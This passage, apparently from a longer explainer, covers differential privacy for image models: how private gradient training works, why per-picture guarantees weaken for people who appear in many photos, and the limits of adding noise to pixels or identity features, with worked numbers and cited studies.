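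Two other properties of differential privacy protect against attacks that defeated k-anonymity. First, nothing done to a result after its release can weaken the guarantee, including matching it with a voter list or trying to restore it with a neural network. Second, the limits for separate releases add up. If two hospitals each publish statistics with ε = 0.5, what they reveal together about Alice is limited by ε = 1, even if neither hospital knows about the other. K-anonymity sets no such limit across multiple tables.

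Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. A model trained with it can still learn that people who wear a certain lanyard work at a certain firm, because it would have learned this even if any single picture had been left out of the training data.

### How private training works

Developers usually train a neural network on batches of examples. For each example, they calculate how to change every parameter slightly to reduce the error, a list of changes called a *gradient*. They then use the gradients from the batch to adjust the parameters. The private version changes this procedure in two places.

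1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Clip it: if its length is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. In symbols, replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's total.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the model, and repeat.
6. Keep account of the privacy spent at each step, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

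With C = 1, for instance, clipping shortens a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). This limits how much any one picture can change the model in one step, and the noise hides the change it does make.

Because of the noise, private training needs very large batches and a lot of data to fill them. For a model with 100 million parameters, with C and σ both set to 1, the noise has a total length of about 10,000, the square root of the number of parameters. A batch of 1,000 examples can produce a combined gradient of at most 1,000, so the noise is at least ten times larger than the signal. With a million examples, the signal can be up to 100 times larger than the noise.

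CLIP is harder to train privately because each image-caption pair also affects the gradients of the others in its batch, so clipping gradients one by one no longer limits each pair's influence. Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* by training a model to write captions instead. They used 233 million pairs from LAION with the faces already blurred, and set ε = 8 per pair. A simple classifier built on the model's features then recognised 65.8 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 56.5 percent for the best earlier private model. The ordinary networks that Yang and colleagues trained on ImageNet averaged 70.0 percent, but they learned from labelled ImageNet pictures throughout.

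That accuracy is respectable, but ε = 8 is a loose limit that allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50 percent to 99.97 percent. A stricter limit reduces performance further. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained with ε = 2, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Both results predate today's strongest models, and the gap between private and ordinary models may have narrowed since.

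Developers can reduce the drawbacks of private training by first training a model on public web data in the ordinary way, then using private training only on a smaller, sensitive set. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini objected in 2022 that web data can be sensitive too. This approach doesn't protect the woman in the bicycle photograph, because her picture is in the public web data.

### One picture or one person

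The privacy guarantee applies to one record at a time, so its strength for a person depends on what counts as a record. Sander and colleagues counted each image-caption pair as one, so their guarantee compares a model trained with a given pair to a model trained without it. The guarantee is weaker for the many people who appear in more than one picture.

If k pictures show the same person, the basic bound for all of them together is kε. The table uses ε = 2 per picture and again omits δ.

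| Pictures of the person | Bound on ε | Attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 50 | 100 | Practically 100% |

At ε = 100 the odds may grow by a factor of about 10⁴³, which is no meaningful limit. The allowance δ grows too. If it is one in ten billion for a single picture, the allowance for 13 pictures is already above 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the inequality then rules nothing out.

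The noise may still defeat an attack on someone with 50 pictures, but the developer no longer has a proof that it will and has to test particular attacks, as with blurring. For a bystander who appears once, the guarantee holds in full unless the dataset contains copies of the photograph from several websites. Removing duplicates before training is therefore part of the protection.

To give a person with 50 pictures a bound of ε = 2, a developer could set ε = 0.04 for every picture, which would require far more noise. Alternatively, the developer could treat all of a person's pictures as one record and clip their combined gradient. As with k-Same, this would probably require running face recognition on everybody. Group photographs make this approach even harder because one picture belongs to several people's records.

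The EDPB's opinion names differential privacy as a technique that regulators should look for, but it doesn't set a value of ε or specify whether the guarantee should apply to each picture or each person. The opinion requires the risk to be insignificant for any person, and a per-picture guarantee doesn't meet that standard for people who appear in many pictures.

### Noise on the picture itself

Private training protects people from those who have only the model, but anyone with the dataset can still look at the pictures. Croft and colleagues distinguish private training from private obfuscation, in which the privacy guarantee applies to the altered picture itself, so its owner can publish it.

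The most direct method adds random noise to every pixel. This makes the unit problem worse, because the privacy guarantee often applies only to pictures that differ in one or a few pixels, while pictures of two people's faces differ in thousands. For a face 224 pixels square, ε = 2 per pixel adds up to a basic bound of about 100,000 for the whole face.

An attacker can exploit this by averaging. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the standard noise for ε = 2 has a standard deviation of about 180 levels, so every pixel looks meaningless. But neighbouring pixels have similar true values and independent noise, so the average of a 16-by-16-pixel block is off by only about 11 levels, provided the program stores the noisy values without cutting them off at 0 and 255. The attacker recovers roughly the 196 block averages that McPherson and colleagues' network used to name more than half the faces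 of 530 celebrities. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only single pixels.

Adding enough noise to an image would protect the whole face, but Croft and colleagues note that the result no longer looks like a face. They and others therefore add noise to a compact description of the face and generate a new picture from the noisy description. In *IdentityDP*, a neural network separates a portrait into features that carry identity and features that carry everything else, such as pose and lighting. The program adds noise only to the identity features, and the network then rebuilds a portrait from both sets.

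The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee covers only the features that received the noise. If the network has left traces of the person's identity in the other features, those traces pass into the new portrait unchanged, so the protection depends on how completely the network has separated identity from the rest of the face. The paper also assumes that if one recognition program fails to match the new face to the person, others will fail too, which only experiments can confirm.
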